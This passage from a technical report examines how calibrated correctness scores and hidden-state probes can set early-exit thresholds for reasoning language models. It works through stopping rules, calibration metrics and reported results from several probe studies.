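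For the same reason, a recalibrated estimator may not stay calibrated when the problems change. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the scores were accurate enough on the full range of training problems to serve as a reward. On the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, however, the mean score was 0.28 but the accuracy was 0.17.

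## From a score to a threshold

An early-exit gate either stops the model and takes its current answer or lets it finish reasoning and takes its final answer. The better choice depends on the chance $p$ that the current answer is right, the chance $v$ that the final answer would be right, and $c$, the cost of finishing divided by the value of a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth ten cents and the remaining tokens cost half a cent, $c$ is 0.05.

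### The stopping rule

The tokens already written cost the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. Stopping is worth $p$ on average and finishing is worth $v - c$, so the gate should stop when

$$p \ge v - c$$

| $p$ | $v$ | $c$ | $v - c$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.886 | 0.05 | 0.836 | Stop |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.29 | Stop |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Continue |

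In the first row, the gate should stop because finishing would raise the chance of a correct answer by 3.6 percentage points but cost the equivalent of five points. In the second row, the gate should also stop, even though the current answer is probably wrong, because finishing would add one point at a cost of two. The last row uses the invented probabilities for the partial trace that ends with Allen's age as 99. Its current answer is even less likely to be right than the second row's, but continuing is clearly worth the money.

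*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule for cascades, in which a small classifier runs first and a larger one runs only if needed. The larger model is worth calling if its chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the cost of the call. The paper also shows that the loss from a wrong decision is exactly the difference between the two sides of the rule, so mistakes near the boundary do little harm. For example, finishing the trace in the first row would waste only 0.014 of a correct answer.

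For reasoning traces, the penalty is usually set per token, as $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, another 5,000 tokens add a penalty of 0.05. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri et al., 2026) interprets $\lambda$ as the gain in the chance of a correct answer that justifies one more token.

The rule compares stopping with finishing, but a gate can also let the model reason a little longer and then decide again. Ehab and colleagues define the value $V$ of a partial trace to include this option:

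$$V = \max\{\,p,\;\; \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{next}}] - \lambda \cdot (\text{tokens in the next step})\,\}$$

Finishing is one way to continue, so continuing is worth at least $v - c$. If $p$ is below $v - c$, the gate should continue. If $p$ is above $v - c$, stopping is better than finishing, but a short continuation may be better than both.

Suppose that in the second row, a short stretch of reasoning would lower the payoff by 0.002 but reveal which of two kinds of trace this is. In one case out of ten, finishing would succeed with probability 0.85. In the other nine, it would succeed with probability 0.25, because the model sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The average is still 0.31. Reasoning briefly, then finishing only the promising traces and stopping the others with their current answer, is worth about 0.35, compared with 0.30 for stopping at once. The simple rule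 misses this gain because $v$ averages over both kinds of trace.

### When a threshold on p is enough

Most early-exit gates compare $p$ with a fixed threshold. This agrees with the stopping rule if $v - c$, where $c$ is the cost, is the same for every trace. For example, if $v$ is always 0.9 and $c$ is always 0.05, the threshold is 0.85.

A threshold on $p$ can be as good as the full rule even when $v$ varies. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this holds, at a constant cost, if $p$ and $p - v$ rank the cases in the same order. For example, suppose $v$ rises linearly from 0.60 to 0.95 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. The gain from finishing then shrinks as $p$ grows, and with $c = 0.05$ the full rule reduces to stopping at $p \ge 0.846$.

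The condition fails when some cases with a low $p$ can be corrected and others cannot. In cascades, this happens if the larger model is a specialist that does well on only some inputs, or if some labels are random, so that no model can predict them. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, describe the same problem in networks that can return a prediction from an intermediate layer. They call an input futile if no layer classifies it correctly. Good calibration gives such an input a low confidence, so it passes through the entire network and is still misclassified. Their alternative score accounts for whether later layers are likely to do better, and it gave a better trade-off between compute and accuracy than calibration did.

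In theory, the loss from a fixed threshold has no upper limit, even if $p$ is known exactly. Ehab and colleagues prove this with two equally common kinds of trace that have the same low $p$, say 0.01. In the first kind, one more token produces the right answer. In the second, the model writes many more tokens, say nine, and ends with a wrong answer. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, the best policy continues the first kind and stops the second, for an average value of 0.455. A threshold on $p$ has to treat both kinds alike, so it gets 0.01 by stopping or 0 by continuing. The penalty is unrealistic for real traces, but the problem doesn't depend on its size, because $p$ alone can't separate the two kinds.

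Evidence from real traces supports the same conclusion, though the effect is smaller. Ehab and colleagues trained a policy directly on correctness minus a token penalty and compared it with a classifier of the same architecture that used a fixed threshold. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B alone used 3,377 tokens per problem and reached 77.4% accuracy. With the classifier it used 2,247 tokens and reached 76.9%, and with the policy it used 1,325 tokens and reached 78.1%. The researchers tested the classifier only at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, so a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap. With GPT-OSS-20B, the policy used fewer tokens than the classifier (728 against 1,055) but was less accurate (89.4% against 92.0%).

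*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov et al., 2026) provides a more direct test. Its system, BELT, has a probe that estimates four probabilities: that the current answer is correct, that the final answer will be correct, that some later answer will be correct, and that the current answer matches the final one. A linear policy then determines when to stop. When accuracy was allowed to fall by one percentage point, a policy using the probe's features saved 9 to 17 percentage points more tokens than one using only $p$ and the length of the trace so far.

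One version of the policy uses only the four probabilities and the length, so its weights are easy to interpret. At high token prices, it stops when the final answer's chance of being correct is low relative to the current answer's, much like the stopping rule. At low prices, it rarely stops, and its decisions depend mostly on length.

### What calibration buys

If the scores are calibrated, the accuracy of the accepted answers equals their mean score. Take the 1,000 invented answers from the previous section and a gate that accepts every answer scored 0.7 or higher. It accepts the 400 answers scored 0.95 and the 300 scored 0.75. Their mean score is 0.864, but only 555 of the 700 are correct, an accuracy of 0.793. Recalibration lowers the two scores to 0.90 and 0.65. Their mean is then 0.793, so an operator could read the accuracy off the scores without labelling another answer. (This assumes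 that the gate checks each trace only once.)

When scores are calibrated, the threshold can also be set from the losses for each kind of mistake. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting wet without one has a loss of 0.9. The best rule is to carry it when the chance of rain is at least 0.1, and this remains the best way to use any calibrated forecast, even a crude one.

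For a gate that accepts or rejects answers, let $L$ be the loss from accepting a wrong answer and $G$ the gain from accepting a right one, both compared with rejecting it. Accepting pays if $pG \ge (1-p)L$, which gives the threshold

$$t = \frac{L}{L + G}$$

If accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the threshold is 0.8. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, trace this formula to medical work from 1975, where it gives the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. In one set of estimates for colorectal cancer, treating a patient who has the disease gains 89 units and treating one who doesn't loses 1, so the threshold is 1/90.

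*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos et al., 2025) summarises these benefits as "no surprises" (the average loss is what the scores predict) and "no regrets" (no other rule based on the same scores would do better). A rule that also uses $v$ may do better, but it requires more of the estimates.

The estimate of $p$ has to be accurate among cases with the same $v$, as well as on average. Suppose that all answers scored $p = 0.80$ fall into two equal groups. In one, $v$ is 0.82 and the current answer is right 70% of the time. In the other, $v$ is 0.92 and the current answer is right 90% of the time. On average 80% are right, so $p$ is calibrated. But even with accurate values of $v$, the rule with a cost of 0.05 makes the wrong choice in both groups. It stops in the first, where finishing would add 12 percentage points, and continues in the second, where finishing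 would add only two.

Calibration on held-out data can make a gate easier to set even when the original scores are poor. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) fits a mapping from confidence to accuracy at each intermediate layer of a network, so a user can choose an accuracy target instead of searching for a confidence threshold. The paper reports that this method consistently improved accuracy over plain confidence thresholds when the models were overconfident.

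### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Suppose $g$ is a strictly increasing function, so that a higher score always remains higher after the transformation. Then

$$p \ge t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(p) \ge g(t)$$

Every gate on the old scores has an equivalent gate on the new ones, with a different threshold. On the 1,000 answers, temperature scaling turned 0.75 into 0.69, so a gate at 0.69 on the new scores accepts the same 700 answers as a gate at 0.75 on the old ones. If an engineer tries all thresholds on labelled data and keeps the best, applying temperature scaling or Platt scaling with a positive slope first does not change the result, because the result depends only on the ranking of the scores, which both methods preserve.

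*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a slightly more general version for functions that never decrease but may be flat in places, such as those from isotonic regression. Recalibrating with such a function creates no new gates, but it can remove some by giving two groups of answers the same score.

The same limit applies to picking the best of several candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores never changes which candidate scores highest.

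*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a gate falls short of an ideal ranking, in which every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. In the running example, 645 of the 1,000 answers are correct. An ideal ranking would put all 645 among the 700 accepted answers, for an accuracy of 92%, compared with the actual 79%. No increasing transformation of the scores can close any of this 13-point gap. Some of it may be impossible to close by any method, because a trace doesn't always contain enough information to predict the outcome. The paper's experiments on images and text confirmed that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Only methods that used more information about each input improved the ranking substantially.

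### When the numerical value matters again

The argument about increasing transformations applies to gates that compare one score with a tuned threshold. The rule $p \ge v - c$ compares two estimates, so changing the scale of only one can change the decision. In the first row of the table at the start of this section, the gate would continue if the estimator gave 0.83 instead of 0.85.

Fitting the decision rule on labelled data can repair some of these errors. Ni and colleagues feed the log-odds of their four probabilities into a linear policy. If the log-odds of one probability are off by a stretch and a shift, which is the kind of error Platt scaling corrects, the policy's weights can compensate. More irregular errors are harder to correct this way.

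Costs also change, and a threshold tuned at one token price is not necessarily right at another. Retuning it requires labelled traces, whereas with calibrated estimates an operator can put the new cost into the formula. BELT keeps the same probe at every price and changes only the small policy, which requires some labelled questions but little computation. Keeping a single fitted policy and moving only its threshold worked nearly as well when the policy used the probe's internal features, but did worse on mathematics when the policy used only the four probabilities.

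Sampling budgets and comparisons across models also need accurate probabilities. Suppose a system has answers from two models and returns the one with the higher score. The first model's answer has a score of 0.80, and its answers with that score are right 70% of the time. The second model's answer has a score of 0.75, and its answers with that score are right 75% of the time. The system would return the first answer, although the second is more likely to be right. Recalibrating each model separately fixes this because it applies a different function to each model's scores, which can change which answer scores higher. Separate recalibration also fixes this problem when several models or subjects share one threshold.

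### Measuring the loss from wrong decisions

ECE counts every gap between score and accuracy, but a gap affects a gate only if it puts cases on the wrong side of the threshold. To measure the damage, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, use a loss of $t$ for accepting a wrong answer and $1 - t$ for rejecting a right one. With these costs, the best threshold for a calibrated score is $t$. If a group of answers has accuracy $q$ and its score lies on the other side of $t$, acting on the score loses $|q - t|$ per answer. For the 1,000 answers, whose ECE is 0.05, this gives:

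| Threshold | Answers wrongly accepted as a group | Average loss over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | None | 0 |
| 0.70 | 300 scored 0.75, with accuracy 0.65 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 300 scored 0.75, with accuracy 0.65 | 0.030 |
| 0.92 | 400 scored 0.95, with accuracy 0.90 | 0.008 |

No threshold loses more than 0.03, and at 0.50 the miscalibration is harmless.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives a starker example. Half the forecasts are 0.4, and for these the event happens 20% of the time. The other half are 0.6, and for these it happens 80% of the time. ECE is 0.2, but a threshold of 0.5 leads to the same decisions as perfect calibration would. A threshold of 0.7 does not, because it rejects the forecasts of 0.6 even though the event happens 80% of the time for them.

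Hu and Wu therefore define the Calibration Decision Loss as a worst case. For a given decision, they compute how much the average payoff would rise if every score were replaced by the actual frequency at that score. They then take the largest such improvement over all possible decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The result always lies within these limits:

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{Calibration Decision Loss} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

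The factor of 2 comes from the payoff scale. If a correct decision has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one 0, choosing the wrong side of 0.5 loses $2|q - 0.5|$ in expectation. ECE often overstates the worst-case loss by a wide margin, but not always, because some forecasts come close to the upper limit.

Hu and Wu explain why with forecasts spread evenly over many values. If there are 10,000 forecasts at 100 values and each is off by 0.1, ECE is 0.1. With a decision threshold of 0.5, only the forecasts within 0.1 of the threshold, about a fifth of them, can fall on the wrong side, so a miscalibrated score of 0.2 or 0.9 does no harm. Even if all the errors in that fifth point across the threshold, the average loss is only about 0.02.

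Unfortunately, the Calibration Decision Loss is as hard to estimate as ECE. Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite sample suffices in general, because the definition allows the comparison with arbitrarily irregular rules. Rossellini and colleagues point out that nobody would take an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. They compare the gate only with monotone rules, which never reject a higher score while accepting a lower one. For this purpose they propose the Cutoff Calibration Error:

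$$\text{Cutoff} = \sup_{I}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - p)\,\mathbf{1}[p \in I]\big]\Big|$$

Here $I$ ranges over all intervals of scores. For each interval, the formula sums the signed differences between outcome and score and divides by the total number of cases. In the running example, the expected number of correct answers in the interval from 0.7 to 1 exceeds the actual number by 50, so the error is 0.05, the same as ECE. If the group at 0.75 had an accuracy of 0.85 instead, its scores would be too low and those at 0.95 too high. ECE would still be 0.05, but the two errors would partly cancel within any interval containing both groups, and the Cutoff Calibration Error would be 0.03.

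The Cutoff Calibration Error never exceeds ECE, and it can be estimated from test data with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. At any threshold, a gate that treats the scores as probabilities loses at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error compared with the best monotone rule.

A low smooth calibration error does not provide this protection. Suppose, in an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, that 75% of answers are correct, and that an estimator scores the correct ones 0.74 and the wrong ones 0.76. Its smooth calibration error is below 0.01, since moving every score to 0.75 would make it perfectly calibrated. But a gate at 0.75 accepts all the wrong answers and rejects all the correct ones. The Cutoff Calibration Error is 0.195, which is large enough to clearly reveal the problem.

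Rossellini and colleagues prove an upper bound on the Cutoff Calibration Error after isotonic regression that holds for any data distribution. They also give a case where Platt scaling leaves a substantial error no matter how much data it is fitted to. But Platt scaling did better on average in the previous section's benchmark of recalibration methods, so isotonic regression is the safer choice mainly when labelled data are plentiful and the shape of the error is unknown.

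### Thresholds when only a bound on the error is known

Sometimes we have no labelled data from the setting where the gate will run, only an estimate of how wrong the scores might be. Even then, treating the scores as accurate can be the best policy for the worst case. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proves this for forecasts that satisfy decision calibration, a weaker condition than full calibration. It roughly requires forecasts to be right on average among the cases that lead to the same action.

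Rothblum and Yona assume less: only that the calibration error is at most $\alpha$. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the largest amount by which some other fixed threshold could have done better, for any scores and outcomes within the bound. Let $t$ be the threshold that follows from the costs. If $t$ lies between $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$, it should stay where it is. Above $1 - \alpha$, the new threshold $\hat t$ depends on which error the bound limits:

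$$\hat t = \min\{1,\; 2t - (1-\alpha)\} \quad\text{for the maximum calibration error}$$

$$\hat t = \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\alpha\, t}{1-t}\Big\} \quad\text{for ECE}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the thresholds move as follows:

| Threshold from costs | With maximum error at most 0.1 | With ECE at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.92 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

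The adjustment moves high thresholds toward 1, where the gate never accepts an answer, and low thresholds toward 0. It is large near both ends because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other there. At $t = 0.95$, accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, so scores that are too high do far more damage than scores that are too low. A bound of $\alpha$ on ECE requires more caution than the same bound on the maximum error, because it allows a small group of cases to be off by much more than $\alpha$.

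Rothblum and Yona tested the adjustment on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The ECE version helped when the model had little training data. It also removed the harm among patients with a shortage of oxygen, for whom the predictions were badly calibrated. With more training data, a large assumed $\alpha$ made decisions too cautious and reduced their value. In this case, the version based on the maximum error also often did so, even when $\alpha$ was set to the error measured on the test data.

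The adjustment is therefore useful only with a realistic bound on ECE. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 before adjustment can accept answers only if that bound is below about 0.053. A test set of a few hundred questions would rarely be enough to establish such a bound, because it takes many cases to detect a miscalibration of a few percentage points.

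## Stopping early with a probe on hidden states

Zhang and colleagues at New York University trained small probes to estimate whether a reasoning model's current answer is correct, then used one of the probes to cut traces short. They report ECE for every combination of six models and four datasets. They also publish their label counts and training settings, so readers can check how much they can conclude about calibration from the ECE values.

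### From traces to labelled answers

In this study, a new chunk begins at any of seven words and phrases that suggest a new line of reasoning, such as "verify" and "another way". Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the reference answer and labelled the intermediate answers. Any chunk without an answer was merged with the nearest chunk that had one.

The paper gives no error rate for Gemini's labels. Gemini also produced the test labels, so a probe that had learned Gemini's systematic mistakes would look better than it is.

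Five of the six models are open models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces from its larger model R1. They have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and are referred to here by short names such as Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. The sixth is QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The datasets are GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, the harder contest problems of AIME, and KnowLogic, a set of synthetic multiple-choice logic questions. Each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset has its own probe, trained on at most 1,000 problems. For Llama-8B on MATH, 1,000 problems gave 6,259 chunks averaging 615 tokens.

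The researchers tried 216 combinations of training settings, ranked the resulting probes by accuracy on a validation set, and chose the smallest of the top ten. They describe the validation set as a random fifth of the chunks. If they did not keep chunks from the same problem together, many validation chunks came from problems also used in training, which would favour probes that identify the problem over probes that detect whether an answer is correct. The test problems are separate, so this would affect the choice of probe but would not leak test answers.

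### Calibration on the same kind of problem

These are the ECE values for probes trained and tested on the same dataset:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

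The paper's introduction gives the ECE as "below 0.1", which is true of 18 of the 24 values. Three more round to 0.10, and the other three are 0.13 or 0.14. The median is still low, at 0.06.

A low ECE can come from a probe that knows little more than the overall accuracy, so the Brier score is a useful second check. The share of correct answers in each test set follows approximately from the accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report. From this share one can calculate the Brier score of a constant estimator that always outputs it. For Llama-8B:

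| Test set | Correct answers | Brier score of constant | Brier score of probe | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| MATH | 70% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| AIME | 12% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| KnowLogic | 45% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

On MATH, the probe removes about a third of the constant's Brier score. On KnowLogic it removes very little, although its ECE of 0.07 looks respectable. On AIME the probe does no better than the constant, even though it ranks the answers well. Its scores must therefore be on the wrong scale, at least for this test set. (The constant has the advantage of knowing the test set's accuracy in advance.)

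In another experiment, the later paragraphs of a chunk improved the probes' discrimination but not their calibration. Zhang and colleagues trained probes for Llama-8B on MATH to predict the coming answer from paragraphs in the middle of a chunk. ECE reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through, but the Brier score kept falling until the end of the chunk. At the halfway mark, accuracy was still ten percentage points below its peak of 79%.

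### How much of the AIME error is chance?

The AIME test set consists of the 30 problems from the 2025 contest. The researchers discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which left only 25 problems and 104 chunks for Qwen-32B. With so few cases, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have a sizeable ECE.

For $n$ independent answers in $K$ equally large bins, the chance gaps average about

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{K\,v}{n}}$$

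where $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. For a calibrated estimator, $v$ equals the expected Brier score, so the published Brier scores can stand in for it. The next table assumes ten bins. Its fourth column treats all chunks as independent, and the fifth assumes a correlation of 0.5 between chunks from the same problem:

| Model | Problems | Chunks | Chance ECE, independent | Chance ECE, correlated | Measured ECE |
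|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 30 | 323 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama-70B | 30 | 318 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 29 | 314 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 29 | 179 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-32B | 25 | 104 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The correlation of 0.5 is a guess and probably overstates the effect, because chunks from one problem don't all land in the same bin. But the measured values mostly lie between the two chance columns, or below the upper end of both estimates, so they are equally weak evidence of miscalibration and of good calibration. A probe whose scores were truly off by 0.10 could easily produce the same figures.

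*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained a probe on 10,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and tested it on 1,000 others, with ten traces each. The probe's ECE was 0.015 for Qwen3-14B and 0.023 for Ministral-3-8B, compared with 0.178 and 0.247 for the confidence the models stated in words. The probe reads the hidden state just before the final answer, after the reasoning has ended, so the result does not apply directly to intermediate answers.

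### Transfer to other problems

When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-8B's other probes on AIME, ECE was 0.25 for the probe trained on GSM8K, 0.28 for the one trained on MATH and 0.31 for the one trained on KnowLogic. Chance cannot explain these values, because even with the largest possible $v$, 0.25, and a correlation of 0.5, the chance gap would be only about 0.17.

The probe trained on KnowLogic had the worst ECE of the three, but its AUROC of 0.81 was slightly above the 0.80 of the probe trained on AIME itself. It ranked the answers well even though its probabilities were inaccurate. A gate could still use this probe with a threshold tuned on AIME, but not by treating a score of 0.85 as an 85% chance that the answer is correct.

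Much of the problem probably comes from the difference in how often the model is right. In the training data, 77% of Llama-8B's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, compared with about 12% on the AIME test set. A probe trained on mostly correct answers will tend to score answers too high when most are wrong. This also affects the probe trained on AIME, because its training problems come from the 1983 to 2024 contests, where 35% of the answers were correct, so the AIME test set is only loosely in distribution for it.

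Results for Qwen-1.5B fit the same explanation. Only 21% of its answers to the KnowLogic logic puzzles used for training were correct. A probe trained on these answers had an ECE of 0.05 on AIME, where about 15% of the answers were correct, but 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.34 on MATH, where more than half were correct. Despite its low ECE on AIME, the probe's AUROC there was only 0.68.

### What a weighted loss does to the scores

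The training method itself can also distort the scores. Because most intermediate answers of a strong model are correct, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the loss on correct answers by a weight $k$. Suppose an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the probe gives it the score $s$. The expected log loss is then

$$-\,k\,p\ln s \;-\; (1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $s$ is zero, so $kp/s = (1-p)/(1-s)$, and solving for $s$ gives

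$$s = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

The weight multiplies the odds of being correct by $k$. Only $k = 1$ leaves the probabilities alone. A smaller weight makes the scores too low:

| True probability | Score with $k$ = 0.60 | Score with $k$ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derive the same formula in different notation and tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect pneumonia with weights equivalent to $k$ = 1, 9 and 99. The scores were calibrated only at $k = 1$, and the other two calibration curves lay close to the ones that the formula predicts. Inverting the formula restored calibration without any further fitting:

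$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

In the probe study, $k$ is the product of $w$, the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the training data, and $\alpha$, a factor that the researchers tuned. Using $w$ alone would give both groups the same total weight. For Llama-8B on MATH, $w$ is 0.30 and the tuned $\alpha$ is 2, so $k$ is 0.60, and the tuning undid part of the distortion.

This happened in most cases. Label counts are available for 20 of the 24 probes (all but those for QwQ-32B), and among these $w$ ranges from 0.18 to 3.9 and $k$ from 0.37 to 1.94. In 16 of the 20, $k$ is closer to 1 than $w$ is. Selection by validation accuracy is a likely reason. Accuracy counts a score above 0.5 as a prediction that the answer is correct, so it is highest when a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5, which requires $k = 1$. However, accuracy favors $k = 1$ only weakly. With $k = 0.60$,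 a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.625, and answers with true probabilities between 0.5 and 0.625 are close to coin flips, so getting them wrong hardly lowers accuracy. Calibration played no part in the choice of $\alpha$, so the search did not control the distortion that remains.

However, the formula predicts a larger calibration error than was measured for Llama-8B on MATH. With $k = 0.60$ and a Brier score of 0.14, it implies an average gap of roughly 0.06 to 0.09, but the measured ECE is 0.03. Two errors may have cancelled. The share of correct answers fell from 77% in the training data to about 70% in the test set, which on its own would make the scores too high, while the weight makes them too low. If so, the good calibration depends on the test set, and correcting for the weight alone could make calibration worse.

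The simplest remedy is to train without weights, since an early-exit gate can use any threshold and doesn't need balanced classes. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) give a further reason in *Misaligned by Design*. On pneumonia detection and image classification, they compared training with a weighted loss to training with an ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards. The second approach did better, even when they judged both by the weighted loss. They attribute this to heavy weights pushing all predictions in one direction, which reduces how much the loss rewards telling cases apart. For pneumonia they used a ratio of 99 to 1. The probes' weights are far milder, so the harm to ranking may be negligible.

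### What the gate achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate with Llama-8B on MATH, limiting each trace to 10,000 tokens. If no intermediate answer reaches the threshold, the model finishes its reasoning.

| Gate | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 88.6% | 0 |
| Threshold 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Threshold 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

At a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%. A static rule that stops every trace after the same number of chunks reached only about 82.5% using a similar number of tokens. That five-point difference amounts to about 25 of the 500 test problems, so the probe clearly contains information about when to stop. The comparison between the two thresholds in the table, 0.85 and 0.90, is much less certain because their accuracies differ by 0.4 percentage points, or about two problems.

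These results do not show whether the scores are calibrated, however. The researchers swept the threshold over the test set and plotted accuracy against tokens. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores would have produced the same curve, with different thresholds along it. For instance, with $k = 0.60$, Caplin and colleagues' correction turns a score of 0.85 into 0.90, so a gate at 0.90 on the corrected scores would stop every trace at the same point as a gate at 0.85 on the original scores. Because the thresholds in the table were not fixed in advance, an operator who had to pick one on other data might also do slightly worse.

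A test of calibration would fix the threshold before looking at the test problems, for example based on how harmful a wrong answer would be. It would then compare the mean exit score of the traces that the gate stopped with their accuracy. If the gate stopped 400 traces at a mean score of 0.95, about 380 of the answers should be right. The overall accuracy of 88.2% doesn't test this, because it also includes the traces that ran to the end. The ECE of 0.03 doesn't either, because it covers every chunk of every trace, including the many after the exit that the gate would never score. Running the same test on AIME with the threshold from MATH would show whether the scores stay calibrated on harder problems. *LYNX* (2025) combines a similar probe with a threshold that carries a statistical guarantee, and doesn't rely on the scores being calibrated.

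These probes can quickly become poorly calibrated outside the setting they were trained in. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) took probes that the New York University group had trained on MATH and applied them before the model had done any reasoning. They gave the model a question followed by a stock sentence saying that it had finished thinking, then used the probe to estimate whether an immediate answer would be right. For Qwen-1.5B, ECE was 0.078 on MATH-500 but 0.407 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For Qwen-7B, it was 0.128 and 0.528. The best threshold varied so unpredictably between tasks and models that Tan and colleagues chose it by hand. This is a harsh test, since the probes had been trained only on hidden states that followed real reasoning, but someone using a fixed threshold of 0.85 would have had no sign of the problem.

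### Predicting the model's final answer

*Reasoning Theater*, by researchers at Goodfire and Harvard, also describes its probes as well calibrated. But these probes learned to predict which of four options, A to D, the model would eventually choose, regardless of whether that option was correct. The models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B, both much larger than those in the first study. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond.

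The probe also differs in design. It is an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of one layer's hidden states over all tokens so far and learns which tokens to weight more. The researchers trained it on randomly shortened traces so that it would work at any point. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU, it predicted the final choice with 88% accuracy. A linear probe on a single token reached only 32%, little better than guessing among four options. Linear probes did well in the first study, but there they read the token at the end of a chunk, where the model had just reached an answer. At an arbitrary point in a trace, the last token's hidden state may contain no information about the answer.

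Predicting the final answer is useful for a gate because it limits how much accuracy can be lost by stopping early. If the exit answer matches the eventual final answer in 95% of cases, stopping can lower accuracy by at most five percentage points, whatever the model's accuracy is. But the probe estimates only whether more reasoning would change the answer, so a high score does not limit the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model that finishes its reasoning is right on 70% of a set of hard questions, and the probe predicts its final choice with a calibrated confidence of 95%. The predicted option is then right between 65% and 75% of the time, and a user who read 0.95 as the probability of a correct answer would overestimate it by 20 to 30 percentage points.

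The evidence for calibration is a set of curves, without ECE or uncertainty intervals. For DeepSeek-R1, the curves stay close to the diagonal on both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the probe is well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers used the MMLU probes without retraining. The paper describes confidence as closely tracking "forced answer accuracy", the accuracy of the answers a model gives when cut off early. This wording does not make clear whether the curves measure correctness or agreement with the model's final answer, and the two can differ widely on a dataset as hard as GPQA-Diamond.

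In the early-exit experiment, the system stopped once the probe's confidence reached 95% and returned the option that the probe favoured. Rounded to whole percentages, Goodfire's summary of *Reasoning Theater* gives these results, with accuracy relative to full reasoning:

| Dataset | Tokens saved, DeepSeek-R1 | Tokens saved, GPT-OSS | Relative accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 | Relative accuracy, GPT-OSS |
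|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 68% | 61% | 97% | 95% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33% | 26% | 101% | 98% |

The apparent gain for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond is about one question of the 157 in the test set. Lowering the threshold to 80% for this model and test set saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

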